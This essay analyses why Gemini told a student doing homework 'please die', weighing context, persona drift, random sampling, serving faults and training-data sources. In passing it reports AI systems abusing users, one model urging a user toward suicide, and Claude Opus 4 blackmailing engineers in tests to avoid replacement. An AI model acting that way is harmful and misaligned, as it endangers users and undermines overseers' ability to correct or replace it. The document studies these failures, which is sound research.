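Some readers thought Gemini had caught Reddy cheating. In *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, the first poster argued that stray text from the test page showed Reddy was cheating on an online test. The poster thought the model had recognised this and responded "appropriately", because someone who cheats in a course on elder abuse is the kind of person who abuses the elderly. Some journalists described the reply in similar but milder terms. Morales wondered whether Gemini was "simply tired of doing its homework", and Futurism's *Google Gemini chatbot explodes* called the chatbot "seemingly fed-up".

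The poster claimed both that the model detected cheating and that it condemned Reddy for it. The first claim is reasonable. To predict text well, a model has to pick up clues about what kind of text it is, and "Question 15 options" strongly suggests a test. People who post their homework online often get rude answers. If Gemini's training data included such exchanges, signs of a test could have made a rude answer more likely.

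This could all have happened without the model considering what Reddy deserved. Another user in the thread, who called the message a failure of design and ethics, made this point by writing that AI "doesn't feel anger, it predicts text". That is a good reason not to treat hostile words as proof of a hostile judgement, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model. A system that predicts text can still represent the fact that someone is cheating, and that representation can affect what it writes. Whether this counts as a judgement depends partly on how the word is defined.

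Even if the model did make a judgement in this sense, it was a bad one. Telling a student to die is out of all proportion to copying quiz answers, and cheating is no evidence of elder abuse. It is also unclear whether Reddy broke any rule. CBS News described him as seeking homework help, and nobody seems to have reported what his course allowed.

The transcript only weakly supports the cheating explanation. Seven earlier prompts contained pasted test questions, six of them with question numbers, and Gemini answered them all. The only new sign of a graded test in the last prompt was "(1 point)". The reply never mentions a test, dishonesty or social work, though a person angry about cheating would probably have mentioned it. "Waste of time and resources" is the only phrase that could refer to the homework, and it appears in a list of much more general insults.

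The reply also opens by calling Reddy "human", which a human critic would hardly do. The other theory in the LessWrong thread explains this better. According to this theory, the conversation resembled a science-fiction plot in which someone keeps asking an AI repetitive questions until it snaps, and the model continued the plot. This would explain both why the reply used the word "human" and why it came after a long series of questions. But 20 homework prompts are not much like a story, and the conversation contains no dialogue or narration to suggest one.

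### The garbled last prompt

The last prompt ran two quiz items together and contained no instruction. If this made the task unclear, the model may have spread its probabilities over many more continuations than usual, including some that safety training had hardly affected.

This explanation fits the timing best, since the prompt just before the hostile reply was the strangest of the 20. It also fits the content of the reply, which ignores both questions. If the usual question-and-answer pattern had broken down, the reply might well have had nothing to do with the quiz.

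But most of the last prompt resembled earlier ones. Three of those had consisted of a bare statement followed by the answer options, and Gemini had given a verdict each time. The last prompt ended in the same way, so with those examples in the model's context, "True" or "False" should have been an easy continuation.

Confusion would also be more likely to produce an answer to only one of the questions, a request for clarification or irrelevant facts about grandparents than abuse. The garbled prompt might explain why the model did not give a normal answer, but something else has to explain the abuse.

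A social media user quoted by PPC Land said that the hostile replies occurred "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space", meaning a blank space at the end of the prompt. An extra space can change how the software divides text into tokens, so it could affect the probabilities of different replies without changing the prompt's meaning. The claim is hard to assess because it includes no counts and does not describe the full prompts. If the user was continuing Reddy's shared chat, the context already contained the abusive message, which could make more abuse likely with or without the space.

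The same user said that waiting a short time or switching to another account "seems to fix things". Context alone doesn't easily explain this, because the same text should give the same probabilities on any account. Google may have been changing something at the time, different accounts may have used different versions of the model, or the user's results may have been due to chance.

### The length of the conversation

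Long conversations can cause persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the character its developer gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Meta's Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Reddy's conversation had 20 rounds, so it was long enough for similar drift.

The type of conversation seems to matter more than its length, however. *The Assistant Axis* studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the user. It covered 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. After every turn, it measured how close the model's internal activity was to its usual state as an assistant. All three models drifted a long way in the therapy-like and philosophical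 conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing.

The researchers also found that bounded tasks, technical questions, and requests for practical advice or text edits kept a model in its assistant character, while emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away. Almost everything Reddy typed belongs to the first group. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model was to the assistant character, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just asked rather than on its earlier position in the conversation.

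In one case, homework-like questions moved a model back towards its assistant persona. A user first told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information, and it gave unethical advice in that role. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its internal activity returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. If Gemini worked similarly, 19 rounds of coursework should have strengthened the assistant persona. Gemma 2 is the most relevant of the three models because Google released it in 2024, but it is a different model from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The simulated users may also have behaved differently from real ones.

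Models also drift back towards their default behaviour in much longer conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play characters such as a vampire or the murderous computer HAL 9000, and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. The models stayed in character less as the conversations went on, especially when users asked for help with practical tasks, and their answers became more like those they gave without a role. They also refused more harmful requests over time.

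*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found the same tendency over 100 turns, as models told to be sarcastic became less adversarial and models told to be cold became warmer. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept up its sarcasm better than the two other models, which suggests that a hostile style may last longer in Gemini once it has begun. That could help explain why people who continued Reddy's chat got more abuse, but it does not explain how the abuse started.

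#### Emotional escalation in Google's models

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Gemma Needs Help*, that a conversation can upset the behaviour of Google's models in particular. They gave nine models tasks, some of them impossible, and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. A tenth model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for frustration and despair. The average score for Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. By then, more than 70% of its conversations had reached a score of at least 5. For models from other companies, the figure was below 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed raised levels of distress and apologised at length for its "astounding inability" to solve a puzzle.

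Further tests showed that much of this frustration came from the context. According to a companion post, also called *Gemma Needs Help*, it almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the rejections with a neutral "Ok", even though the puzzles were still impossible. It also fell sharply when they replaced the model's own earlier replies with a placeholder. Apparently, each slightly distressed reply had made a more distressed one more likely.

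Neither condition was present in Reddy's conversation. He never told Gemini that it was wrong, even when it was, and the closest he came to dissatisfaction was asking it to "add more" early on. Gemini's earlier replies showed no distress that could have built up. The models in these experiments also attacked themselves rather than the user. Soligo and colleagues traced the problem in Gemma to the training after pre-training, so other Google models could have a similar weakness, but the researchers did not test the 1.5 generation.

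#### Getting lost

Models also make more mistakes in long conversations, so some might think Gemini had become generally unstable. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models' best results were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst results grew a lot. The models tended to guess before they had all the information and then rely on their wrong guesses.

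Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse in multi-turn conversations because they misread what the user wants, rather than because they lose ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained several small models to recover between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance, but report that even the leading models still have the problem.

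This research has little bearing on Reddy's case. The models' answers became less accurate, not abusive. The drop in accuracy also depended on users leaving out information that they supplied later, whereas each of Reddy's quiz prompts could be answered on its own. Gemini got one quiz question wrong, but it was the first, and its accuracy did not visibly decline afterwards. The conversation's length is the weakest of the four candidate explanations. Its effect would be gradual, but the reply just before the abuse was as brief and neutral as Reddy had asked.

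### Why other students get ordinary answers

The main objection to all these explanations is that many students paste homework into chatbots, much of it on subjects such as abuse, war and suicide, and get ordinary answers. They also copy stray page text, and some are certainly cheating, so none of these features can be enough to produce a message like this one. Reddy's own conversation supports the objection, since it had most of these features for many turns before anything went wrong.

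The usual reply is that context need not be sufficient to matter. It may raise a tiny probability by a large factor and still leave it small. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of a hostile reply is one in a billion in an average chat and that a certain kind of context makes it 10,000 times more likely, or one in 100,000. If 50,000 students have such a conversation, the chance that at least one of them gets a hostile reply is

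$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{50{,}000} \approx 0.39$$

Without the effect of context, it would be about 0.00005. Even with that effect, almost all the students would get ordinary answers, and each could truthfully say that the context was harmless.

A factor of that size is quite possible for a single token. In the softmax formula, raising a token's score by d multiplies its odds against the other tokens by e to the power d/T, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, an increase of 9.2 multiplies the odds by about 10,000. If that token came early in the reply, the rest could follow from it.

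There is also evidence that particular prompts can make bizarre replies much more common. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find ordinary-looking prompts that trigger strange or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B. They collected more than 1,300 such patterns and resampled the replies to see how often each behaviour occurred. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%.

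In one case, a user who had spent three hours scrubbing the kitchen floor asked for the best grout cleaner, and a model called Inkling recommended baking soda, then made a sexual advance. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, told a user worried about the cost of his medical care to end his life for his family's sake. Chowdhury and colleagues say they do not yet know why the models do this.

These cases make the reply to the objection more credible, because they show that a prompt can look unremarkable to a person and still have a large effect on a model. But the searches were designed to find such prompts, so they do not show how often users come across them. They also used single prompts and models from 2026. The user in the Qwen case had described himself as a drain on his family, which gave the model a theme to continue, whereas Reddy had written nothing comparable about himself.

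The top-p cut-off weakens the argument if it relies on very small probabilities. If the app used one, raising a token's chance from one in a billion to one in 100,000 would usually make no difference, because the cut-off would remove the token either way. The context would have had to make each word of the hostile opening likely enough to pass. The first two words, "This is", could easily have passed, since they could also begin an ordinary answer such as "This is false". The reply clearly departs from the quiz at the next word, "for". A garbled prompt could have helped that word pass by lowering the probability of the normal continuations, so that the cut-off let more unusual ones through.

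People also looked for an explanation after seeing the abusive message, and a conversation of 20 prompts will nearly always contain something that seems to explain it. If Reddy had been studying the First World War, they would probably have blamed that topic instead. A proper test would change one feature at a time, for instance by removing the questions about abuse or tidying up the last prompt, and count the hostile replies over a very large number of reruns on the same model. No outsider can run that test now, because Google has retired the 1.5 models.

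## Could it have been an unlucky draw or a technical fault?

Chance played some part in the message, because the software behind Gemini picks tokens at random. If the conversation had raised the probability of a hostile reply to 10%, it would be misleading to call the message bad luck, but if the probability was one in a million, the conversation explains very little. Another possibility is a serving fault, in which the model may have given sensible probabilities that the hardware or software running it failed to follow.

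Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that from an algorithmic point of view there was "nothing really special about" the failure, since nobody can predict how such software will react in every situation. But she also thought Gemini had based its reply on the negative theme of the conversation, which is a version of the context explanation. The two explanations are compatible, so the argument is mostly about how likely such a reply was.

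### The odds of an unlucky opening

The softmax formula gives a simple rule for how likely a bad draw is. It depends on the gap between a token's score (engineers call these raw scores logits) and the score of the best token. With a gap of d and a temperature of T, the odds of the token against the best one are

$$\frac{P(\text{token})}{P(\text{best token})} = e^{-d/T}$$

Suppose the first token of a hostile reply scored 12 below the highest-scoring token. This figure is invented, because nobody outside Google knows the real scores, but it illustrates how much the token's chance of being picked depends on the temperature.

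| Temperature | Odds against the best token |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 4 in 100 million |
| 1.0 | About 6 in a million |
| 1.5 | About 3 in 10,000 |

The transcript is evidence against a high temperature as the explanation. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 makes the hostile token more than 9,000 times as likely relative to the best one, but it also raises the odds of every other unlikely token. If 1,000 tokens all scored 12 below the best one, the software would pick one of them about once every 160 tokens at a temperature of 1, but about once every four at 1.5. At that rate Gemini could hardly have written 19 coherent answers, or a hostile reply with faultless grammar.

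Gemini 1.5 Flash had a default temperature of 1 for developers. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) points out that this is the only value at which the software samples from the exact probabilities the model learned. If the app used the same setting, the temperature did not raise the probability of the hostile opening above what the model had learned in training.

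A low temperature would not have reliably prevented the message either. It helps only if the token with the highest score is harmless. If the conversation had given a hostile opening the highest score, a temperature near zero would have produced it almost every time.

For the message to have been an unlucky draw, only its opening had to be unlikely. Once the context contained "This is for you, human", the chance that the rest would be hostile, in whatever wording, was probably quite high. The exact wording of the message was very improbable whatever the cause, but so is the exact wording of almost any reply of that length.

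Gemini 1.5 Flash, probably the model Reddy used, has produced an extreme example of a reply running on after a bad start. In *Random Endless \n Output in Gemini API 1.5 Pro Responses*, a thread that Daniel_Khuny started on Google's developer forum, a developer posted the record of a failed request. The model was asked to rate a short text and quote from it. Partway through the quotation, it produced a line break instead of a specially coded dash, then tab characters until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The average log-probability of a token in the record was about −0.0004, or a probability of 99.96%. Multiplied over the whole output, this gives the thousands of useless characters a probability of about 3%.

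Insults are less repetitive than tabs, so a run of them would be less likely to continue. Still, after two or three sentences beginning "You are a", another one was likely to follow.

### What a cut-off would have allowed

A top-p cut-off makes the simplest version of the bad-luck explanation very hard to believe. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a token can be picked only if it and all the tokens ranked below it have a combined probability of more than 5%. No lower-ranked token can be more likely than the token itself, so a token with a probability of six in a million would need more than 8,000 others below it to reach 5%. After a true-or-false question, a handful of openings presumably hold nearly all the probability, so the model could not have picked such a token by bad luck unless the context had already made it far more likely.

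The bad-luck explanation is more plausible if the opening contained several mildly unlikely tokens instead of one very unlikely one, because the mildly unlikely tokens could each have passed the sampling threshold. Suppose that three tokens each scored 4 below the best alternative, instead of one scoring 12 below. Each would have odds of about 1 in 55, and the odds of all three together would again be about six in a million. But a token at 1 in 55 can pass a threshold of 0.95 if the probability at that point is spread over enough tokens. "This is for you," is an odd answer to a quiz but not a hostile one, and only "human" makes it sound clearly like science fiction.

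Google does not appear to have published the temperature or cut-off the Gemini app used in November 2024. If the app had no cut-off, it could have drawn a single very unlikely token.

The thread about endless newlines describes a failure where the cut-offs are known. Daniel_Khuny's requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro used a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 10, which keeps only the ten most likely tokens. The same request usually worked, but the model sometimes filled its reply with newlines. Unless the software ignored these settings, the first bad token must have been among the top ten. So the failure occurred at random, but something had already made it likely.

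Other developers in the thread traced the problem, at least in their own cases, to requests where the model had to produce accented letters, emojis or coded characters inside structured data. Two of them stopped it by changing how their prompts handled such characters. One team that had sent more than a million requests in a week saw the problem in about 30% of the replies. Another developer found that some prompts triggered it every time and others only occasionally. A user who saw just one of these failures could easily have called it bad luck.

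The Gemini app wrote several drafts for each prompt, which is further evidence against pure chance. Suppose there were three, each with a six-in-a-million chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one was hostile is about 18 in a million, but the chance that all three were is about 2 in 10 quadrillion. After an unlucky draw, the app would therefore still have had two ordinary drafts, and it would have had to rank a stream of abuse above a plain "False". But if the context had made half of all possible replies hostile, all three drafts would be hostile one time in eight. This argument assumes that the app ranked its drafts properly for this prompt, which is uncertain, since its safety check clearly did not work.

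### Faults in the hardware or software

Chatbots sometimes fail because of technical faults in the systems that run them. On 20 February 2024, many ChatGPT users began to receive gibberish. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced this to an update meant to improve the service. The update had introduced a bug in the step where the software chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The small programs that do these calculations gave wrong results on certain arrangements of graphics chips, so the software chose slightly wrong numbers and produced sequences of words that made no sense. OpenAI identified the problem within minutes of opening its investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally again less than eight hours later.

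A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT* compared ChatGPT's malfunction to the effect of a higher temperature. The comparison fits what users saw. Gizmodo quoted one user who wrote that replies began normally and then would "devolve into nonsense". The message to Reddy, by contrast, was off topic from its first sentence and stayed coherent to the end.

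Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had a more complicated set of problems in August and early September 2025. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, described three faults that overlapped:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that did not belong, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies.
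- A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the software drop the most probable token, as the software company Rootly explains in its account.

These faults looked at first like normal variation in the quality of replies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. A fault that affects only some requests can therefore last a long time before anyone can distinguish it from chance.

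The symptoms do not always show which part of the system is at fault either. When users complained in 2026 that Claude's programming tool had got worse, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes to the products built around the model, while the systems that generate the tokens were working properly. In *Gemini 3.1 Went Off The Rails*, spinalpandora50 described stray text, some of it in Spanish, that had stopped by the time of the post. The user suspected that the conversation had grown too long, and someone who replied on the forum agreed, but a fault that Google had since repaired could have produced the same text.

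#### A fault that lasted for one token

Most of these faults garbled the text or made it worse in ordinary ways, whereas Reddy got a fluent message. A persistent fault would probably have damaged it. If a fault had corrupted 5% of tokens at random, the chance of 80 clean tokens in a row would be under 2%. At 1%, the chance would be about 45%, so a rare fault could have left the rest of the message intact.

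A technical fault could also have picked the opening. A single wrong token would have gone into the context like any other, and a model working normally would then have continued from it. A fault explains the opening better than ordinary bad luck in one respect, because a fault that gave the wrong token a high probability, as one of Anthropic's did, could have let it pass a cut-off that would normally have removed it.

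But the fault would have had to produce one of the few tokens that lead to a speech against a "human". Most wrong tokens lead to a typo, a foreign word or an odd sentence from which the model recovers. Dropping the best token, as Anthropic's compiler fault did, tends to promote the next best one, which after a true-or-false question is probably just the wrong answer. The fault could not have supplied the rest of the speech, so the model must already have been capable of writing it.

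Faults of this kind also tend to affect many people. ChatGPT's gibberish caused a wave of complaints within hours, but there seems to have been no similar wave around the time of the message to Reddy. Google called it an isolated incident, and its main announced measure was to stop people from continuing that one conversation, which would make little sense as a response to a broken server. A very brief fault might have gone unnoticed, though, because slightly odd answers to other users would not have made the news.

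#### A conversation cut short

One commenter in *The Machine Snaps* (2024), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, suggested that the conversation had become too long for the model and that the app had cut off the beginning. This would have left a fragment about harassment and "verbal intimidation" at the top, where the model would have treated it as an instruction. The commenter first thought that the fragment came from Google's built-in instructions, but later conceded that the user might have pasted it in. The fragment appears to be one of the answer options in Reddy's quiz.

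The theory would explain why the abuse came late and why nothing in the last prompt called for it. However, Reddy's conversation was far shorter than the 32,000 tokens the free app could take in, so the app would have had no reason to cut anything unless a fault had imposed a much lower limit. The cut would also have had to fall in the middle of a quiz question, and the model would have had to follow the fragment rather than the polite answers after it. The commenter added that replies went back to normal once the fragment dropped out of the context. People who continued the shared chat got more abuse instead, though the hostile message was by then part of the context and could have caused that on its own.

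### What people got by continuing the chat

On 15 November Kol Tregaskes posted screenshots on X in which another user, Snazzah, continued the shared conversation by answering the abusive message with "But I don't want to". PPC Land reproduces one of Tregaskes's posts, which describes two hostile drafts of the reply. The first argued that everyone would be better off if the user died, and the other urged the user to go ahead.

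PPC Land's account is inconsistent about the third draft. In the main text, all three drafts were harmful before Gemini switched to a message about crisis services, but in the list of key facts at the end, the third draft was the one that offered those services. The post it reproduces mentions only the two hostile drafts, so it doesn't settle the matter. The article also says that several users independently verified the problem and that a "technical investigation" revealed a trigger, but its only evidence for the trigger is a remark by one user, sasuke_420.

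Even if all three drafts were hostile, we could learn little from them about the original message. By then the context contained a paragraph of abuse from Gemini and a reply from the user that invited more, so further hostility was much more likely, whatever had caused the first message. Gemma's earlier replies had a similar effect in the experiments on distress.

The continuations support the idea that only the opening had to be unlikely. At least two of the three drafts were hostile, so the chance of a hostile draft was far above one in a million by then. The drafts also came from another user's session two days later, probably on different servers, so the abuse could continue even if a fault in Reddy's session had not persisted.

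#### The trailing space

The trigger that sasuke_420 reported was a space at the end of the prompt. A later test, reported on Google's developer forum in *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, makes it more credible that one space can matter. Another user asked Gemini 3 Flash about 60 times to locate 156 objects in the same photo, and three objects were missing from 80% of the results. The user then noticed a stray space at the end of the prompt. In 20 further tests, apparently without the space, the same error occurred only once.

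The user had set the temperature to 0, which should make the software always choose the most likely token, but identical requests still produced different results. Something in the system other than sampling must have caused this, so random sampling is not the only possible reason that the same prompt can get two different replies.

This was one person's test of a much later model on an unrelated task. It shows that a space can change which of two ordinary outputs a model produces when both are about equally likely. Turning a quiz answer into abuse would be a much larger change. It is also unclear whether Reddy's last prompt ended with a space. Text copied from a web page often does, but the shared page may not have preserved it.

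#### Waiting and switching accounts

The only reported detail that fits a serving fault better than the other explanations is sasuke_420's claim that waiting or switching accounts ended the problem. Anthropic's post-mortem describes "sticky" routing, in which a user whose request went to a faulty server was likely to get the same server next time. If Gemini's system worked similarly, a user might have been stuck with a bad server until the system moved them or they signed in with a different account.

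But if Reddy's prompts had kept going to such a server, the earlier answers he received should have shown some damage too, unless the fault began just before the last prompt.

Chance could also explain the claim. If 30% of replies were hostile, someone who switched accounts and tried three more times would get three harmless replies about a third of the time. The developer who tested the trailing space had similar grounds for suspecting the timing. The only error in the last 20 tests came among the five requests sent five seconds apart, not the 15 sent a minute apart. Even if timing made no difference, a single error would fall among those five a quarter of the time.

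### Rerunning the last prompt

A proper rerun would leave out the hostile reply and give the model the first 19 exchanges and the last prompt, as it received them on 13 November. The result would depend on how likely a hostile reply was given that context. The table shows the chance of getting at least one hostile reply in a given number of reruns.

| Chance of a hostile reply each time | 10 reruns | 100 reruns | 1,000 reruns |
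|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A repeat within ten reruns would be nearly decisive evidence that the original message wasn't an extraordinary piece of luck, because it would be about 65,000 times more likely if the rate were 10% than if it were one in a million. Ten harmless replies would be much weaker evidence. They would occur about 35% of the time at a rate of 10%, and almost always at a rate of one in a million, so they would favour the lower rate by a factor of less than three. A hundred harmless replies would be better evidence, but would still be compatible with a rate of 1 or 2%.

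This makes sasuke_420's remark potentially important. If sasuke_420 had the app answer Reddy's last prompt again and often got abuse, pure chance can almost be ruled out. If the user only typed new messages after the abuse, the remark has no bearing on how the abuse started. We don't know which the user did.

The LessWrong post *Anomalous Tokens on Gemini 3.0 Pro* describes a user of a later model who reran a prompt after it failed. During a long conversation about some software, the user asked for installation instructions. Gemini produced a summary of its reasoning about tumours, then a long string of repeated fragments in several languages. The user deleted the prompt and submitted it again in the same conversation, and Gemini gave ordinary instructions. Another person tried to trigger the failure at temperatures of 1 and 0, without success.

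One normal reply on a rerun shows only that this context did not always produce gibberish. If the failure rate had been 50%, a single rerun would have come out normal half the time. The rerun also doesn't distinguish an unlucky draw from a technical fault, because either would probably have disappeared on the second attempt.

Google could have told these explanations apart without relying on repeats. A model can compute the probability of existing text, so engineers could have given it the conversation followed by the hostile reply and read off each token's probability. Google's own service could return an average of such figures, as the record of the run of tabs shows. If the context was responsible, the opening tokens should be reasonably probable. If the reply was an unlucky draw, at least one of them should be improbable but still within the cut-off. If a token's correctly computed probability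 was too low to pass the cut-off, something must have gone wrong in the hardware or software. Engineers would need the original model, settings and complete context, including any instructions that Reddy could not see.

Outsiders could once have tested part of the explanation on any Gemini model that accepted a prefill, which is text the developer writes as the start of the model's reply. They could have used "This is for you, human" as the prefill in repeated runs and counted how often the model continued with abuse and how often it recovered. Google now tells developers to remove prefills when they move to its latest Flash models. In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a developer complains that these models reject requests containing prefills, and that safety researchers can no longer vary the temperature to find out where a model's behaviour breaks down.

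## Where could the model have learned such words?

Gemini learned the language of its hostile reply in training, though an unusual prompt, unlucky random sampling or a serving fault could have triggered the reply. People who discussed the message often treated its trigger and the source of its words as one question, but the two may have little to do with each other. For example, if Gemini learned to write this way from science fiction, that doesn't explain why the abuse came after Question 16, because the same fiction was in its training data when it wrote the 19 polite answers.

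People have proposed four sources: fiction about machines that despise humans, abuse of people who ask for homework help online, writing by depressed or self-hating people, and text that someone planted. Each proposal would have to explain different things depending on whether the model copied the message or composed it.

### Copied or composed?

Nobody appears to have found the passage in any text from before November 2024. Quotewise, a quotation site, attributes the nearest known line to the science-fiction novelist Dennis E. Taylor: "you are a scourge on the universe. Do it a favor and disappear." It resembles the end of the message, but few of the words match. The lack of an earlier copy is only weak evidence against copying, because Google may have trained Gemini on pages that have gone offline or that search engines do not cover.

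Searching the training data itself would be better. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes all the training data. The tool compares a reply with up to 4.6 trillion tokens of text and finds word-for-word matches in about 4.5 seconds. In one example, it traced the words "I'm going on an adventure", from a Tolkien-style story by the model, to fan fiction about hobbits. Only Google could run such a search for Gemini. Liu and colleagues warn that even a match would not prove that the document caused the model to write those words.

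Short matches would mean very little. "Burden on society" and "waste of time and resources" are stock phrases, so they must appear in a vast number of documents. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had an OLMo model continue Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some it could not have seen. When they checked only the next ten tokens, the model reproduced the unseen passages about 24% as often as the ones it had trained on, because the text was predictable.

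They therefore recommend a matched comparison, in which a passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than almost all similar passages that were not in its training data. Google could have run this test on the message, which is long enough for it. But a comparison with insults written by people could have made the message look memorised even if it wasn't, because a model tends to give its own writing a high probability even when that writing is original.

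Long copied passages are also rare in ordinary use. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots everyday writing tasks and looked for strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in ten terabytes of web text. Such strings made up about 7% of the output of Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro, the only Gemini models tested and the ones with the lowest rate. Across all the models, only about 2.5% of replies contained a match of 100 characters. The message to Reddy is almost 300 characters long, so copying all of it from one place would have been very unusual, though not impossible. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the models before Gemini 2.0 memorised long texts at a much higher rate than their successors.

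The wording suggests that the model was filling a pattern with familiar phrases rather than reciting someone's speech. Four sentences in a row take the form "You are a ... on ...", with "burden", "drain", "blight" and "stain" in the first gap. People normally call an ugly building "a blight on the landscape", and it is an odd thing to call a student. PPC Land reported that when another user continued the chat, Gemini produced new abuse, including the claim that the user "would be happier in the afterlife". So the model could compose such text, at least once the first message was in its context.

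If the model composed the message, it could have drawn on several sources. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for explaining what models do, points out that word-for-word matching cannot show how a model combined its sources.

### Fiction about hostile machines

HotHardware's *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student ‘You’re A Burden, Please Die’* called the reply "Agent Smith-like", after the computer program in *The Matrix* that tells a captive that human beings are a disease. Fiction of this kind is the best explanation for why the model addressed the student as "human", since machines and aliens in stories often speak to people that way, but people rarely do. Such fiction could also explain why the insults mention the earth and the universe. A commenter on *Why is Gemini telling the user to die* compared the chat to a science-fiction plot and thought that the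 model had an "antihuman persona" that its later training had not suppressed enough.

Other features of the message are less typical of hostile machines in fiction. Agent Smith condemns the whole species, whereas the message is addressed to one person, "You and only you". Such machines also tend to talk about themselves and what they want, but the message never uses the word "I". And a machine that despised humans would be more likely to give an order than to say "please".

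There is good evidence that models can learn from fiction how an AI behaves. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training passages had most affected particular replies from an early Anthropic assistant. In one reply, the assistant said it did not want to be shut down. The passages that most influenced this reply were largely science fiction about humanlike AIs, many of which wanted to survive, though one was about a human's survival instinct. The researchers found no near-identical sentences and concluded that the model was imitating the passages abstractly rather than copying them. The message to Reddy could have come from fiction in the same way, even if no story contained its words.

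Anthropic has since blamed fiction for more serious misbehavior by Claude Opus 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented test scenarios to avoid being replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model trained on new stories about well-behaved AIs misbehaved less, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

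Anthropic was less cautious in public, writing on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Good stories do help, but that does not prove that bad ones caused the problem.

#### Training models with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the causal claim more directly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. They filtered a second model's data to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, negatively. This removed about 9% of the data. The other two models got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles,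 research papers and science fiction, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions acted badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. The bad choice typically involved something like deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 tested whether the effect would spread to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any safety training.

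| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs acting badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs acting well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. The added documents about bad AIs raised the rate by only six percentage points and had no effect on the other scenarios. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so both 45% and 51% are close to chance. The filtered model is more relevant to Gemini, because it suggests that the AI-related text already on the web makes models behave worse. But the filter removed neutral discussions of AI as well as stories about villains, so the result does not show that the stories were responsible.

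All four models then went through the same safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had seen extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so reading about bad AIs doesn't necessarily produce a bad AI.

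These were small models, and the researchers measured strategic choices rather than insults. Telling a student to die would not help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. The results make it plausible that Gemini had learned to write as a hostile machine, but not that it would do so during a homework session.

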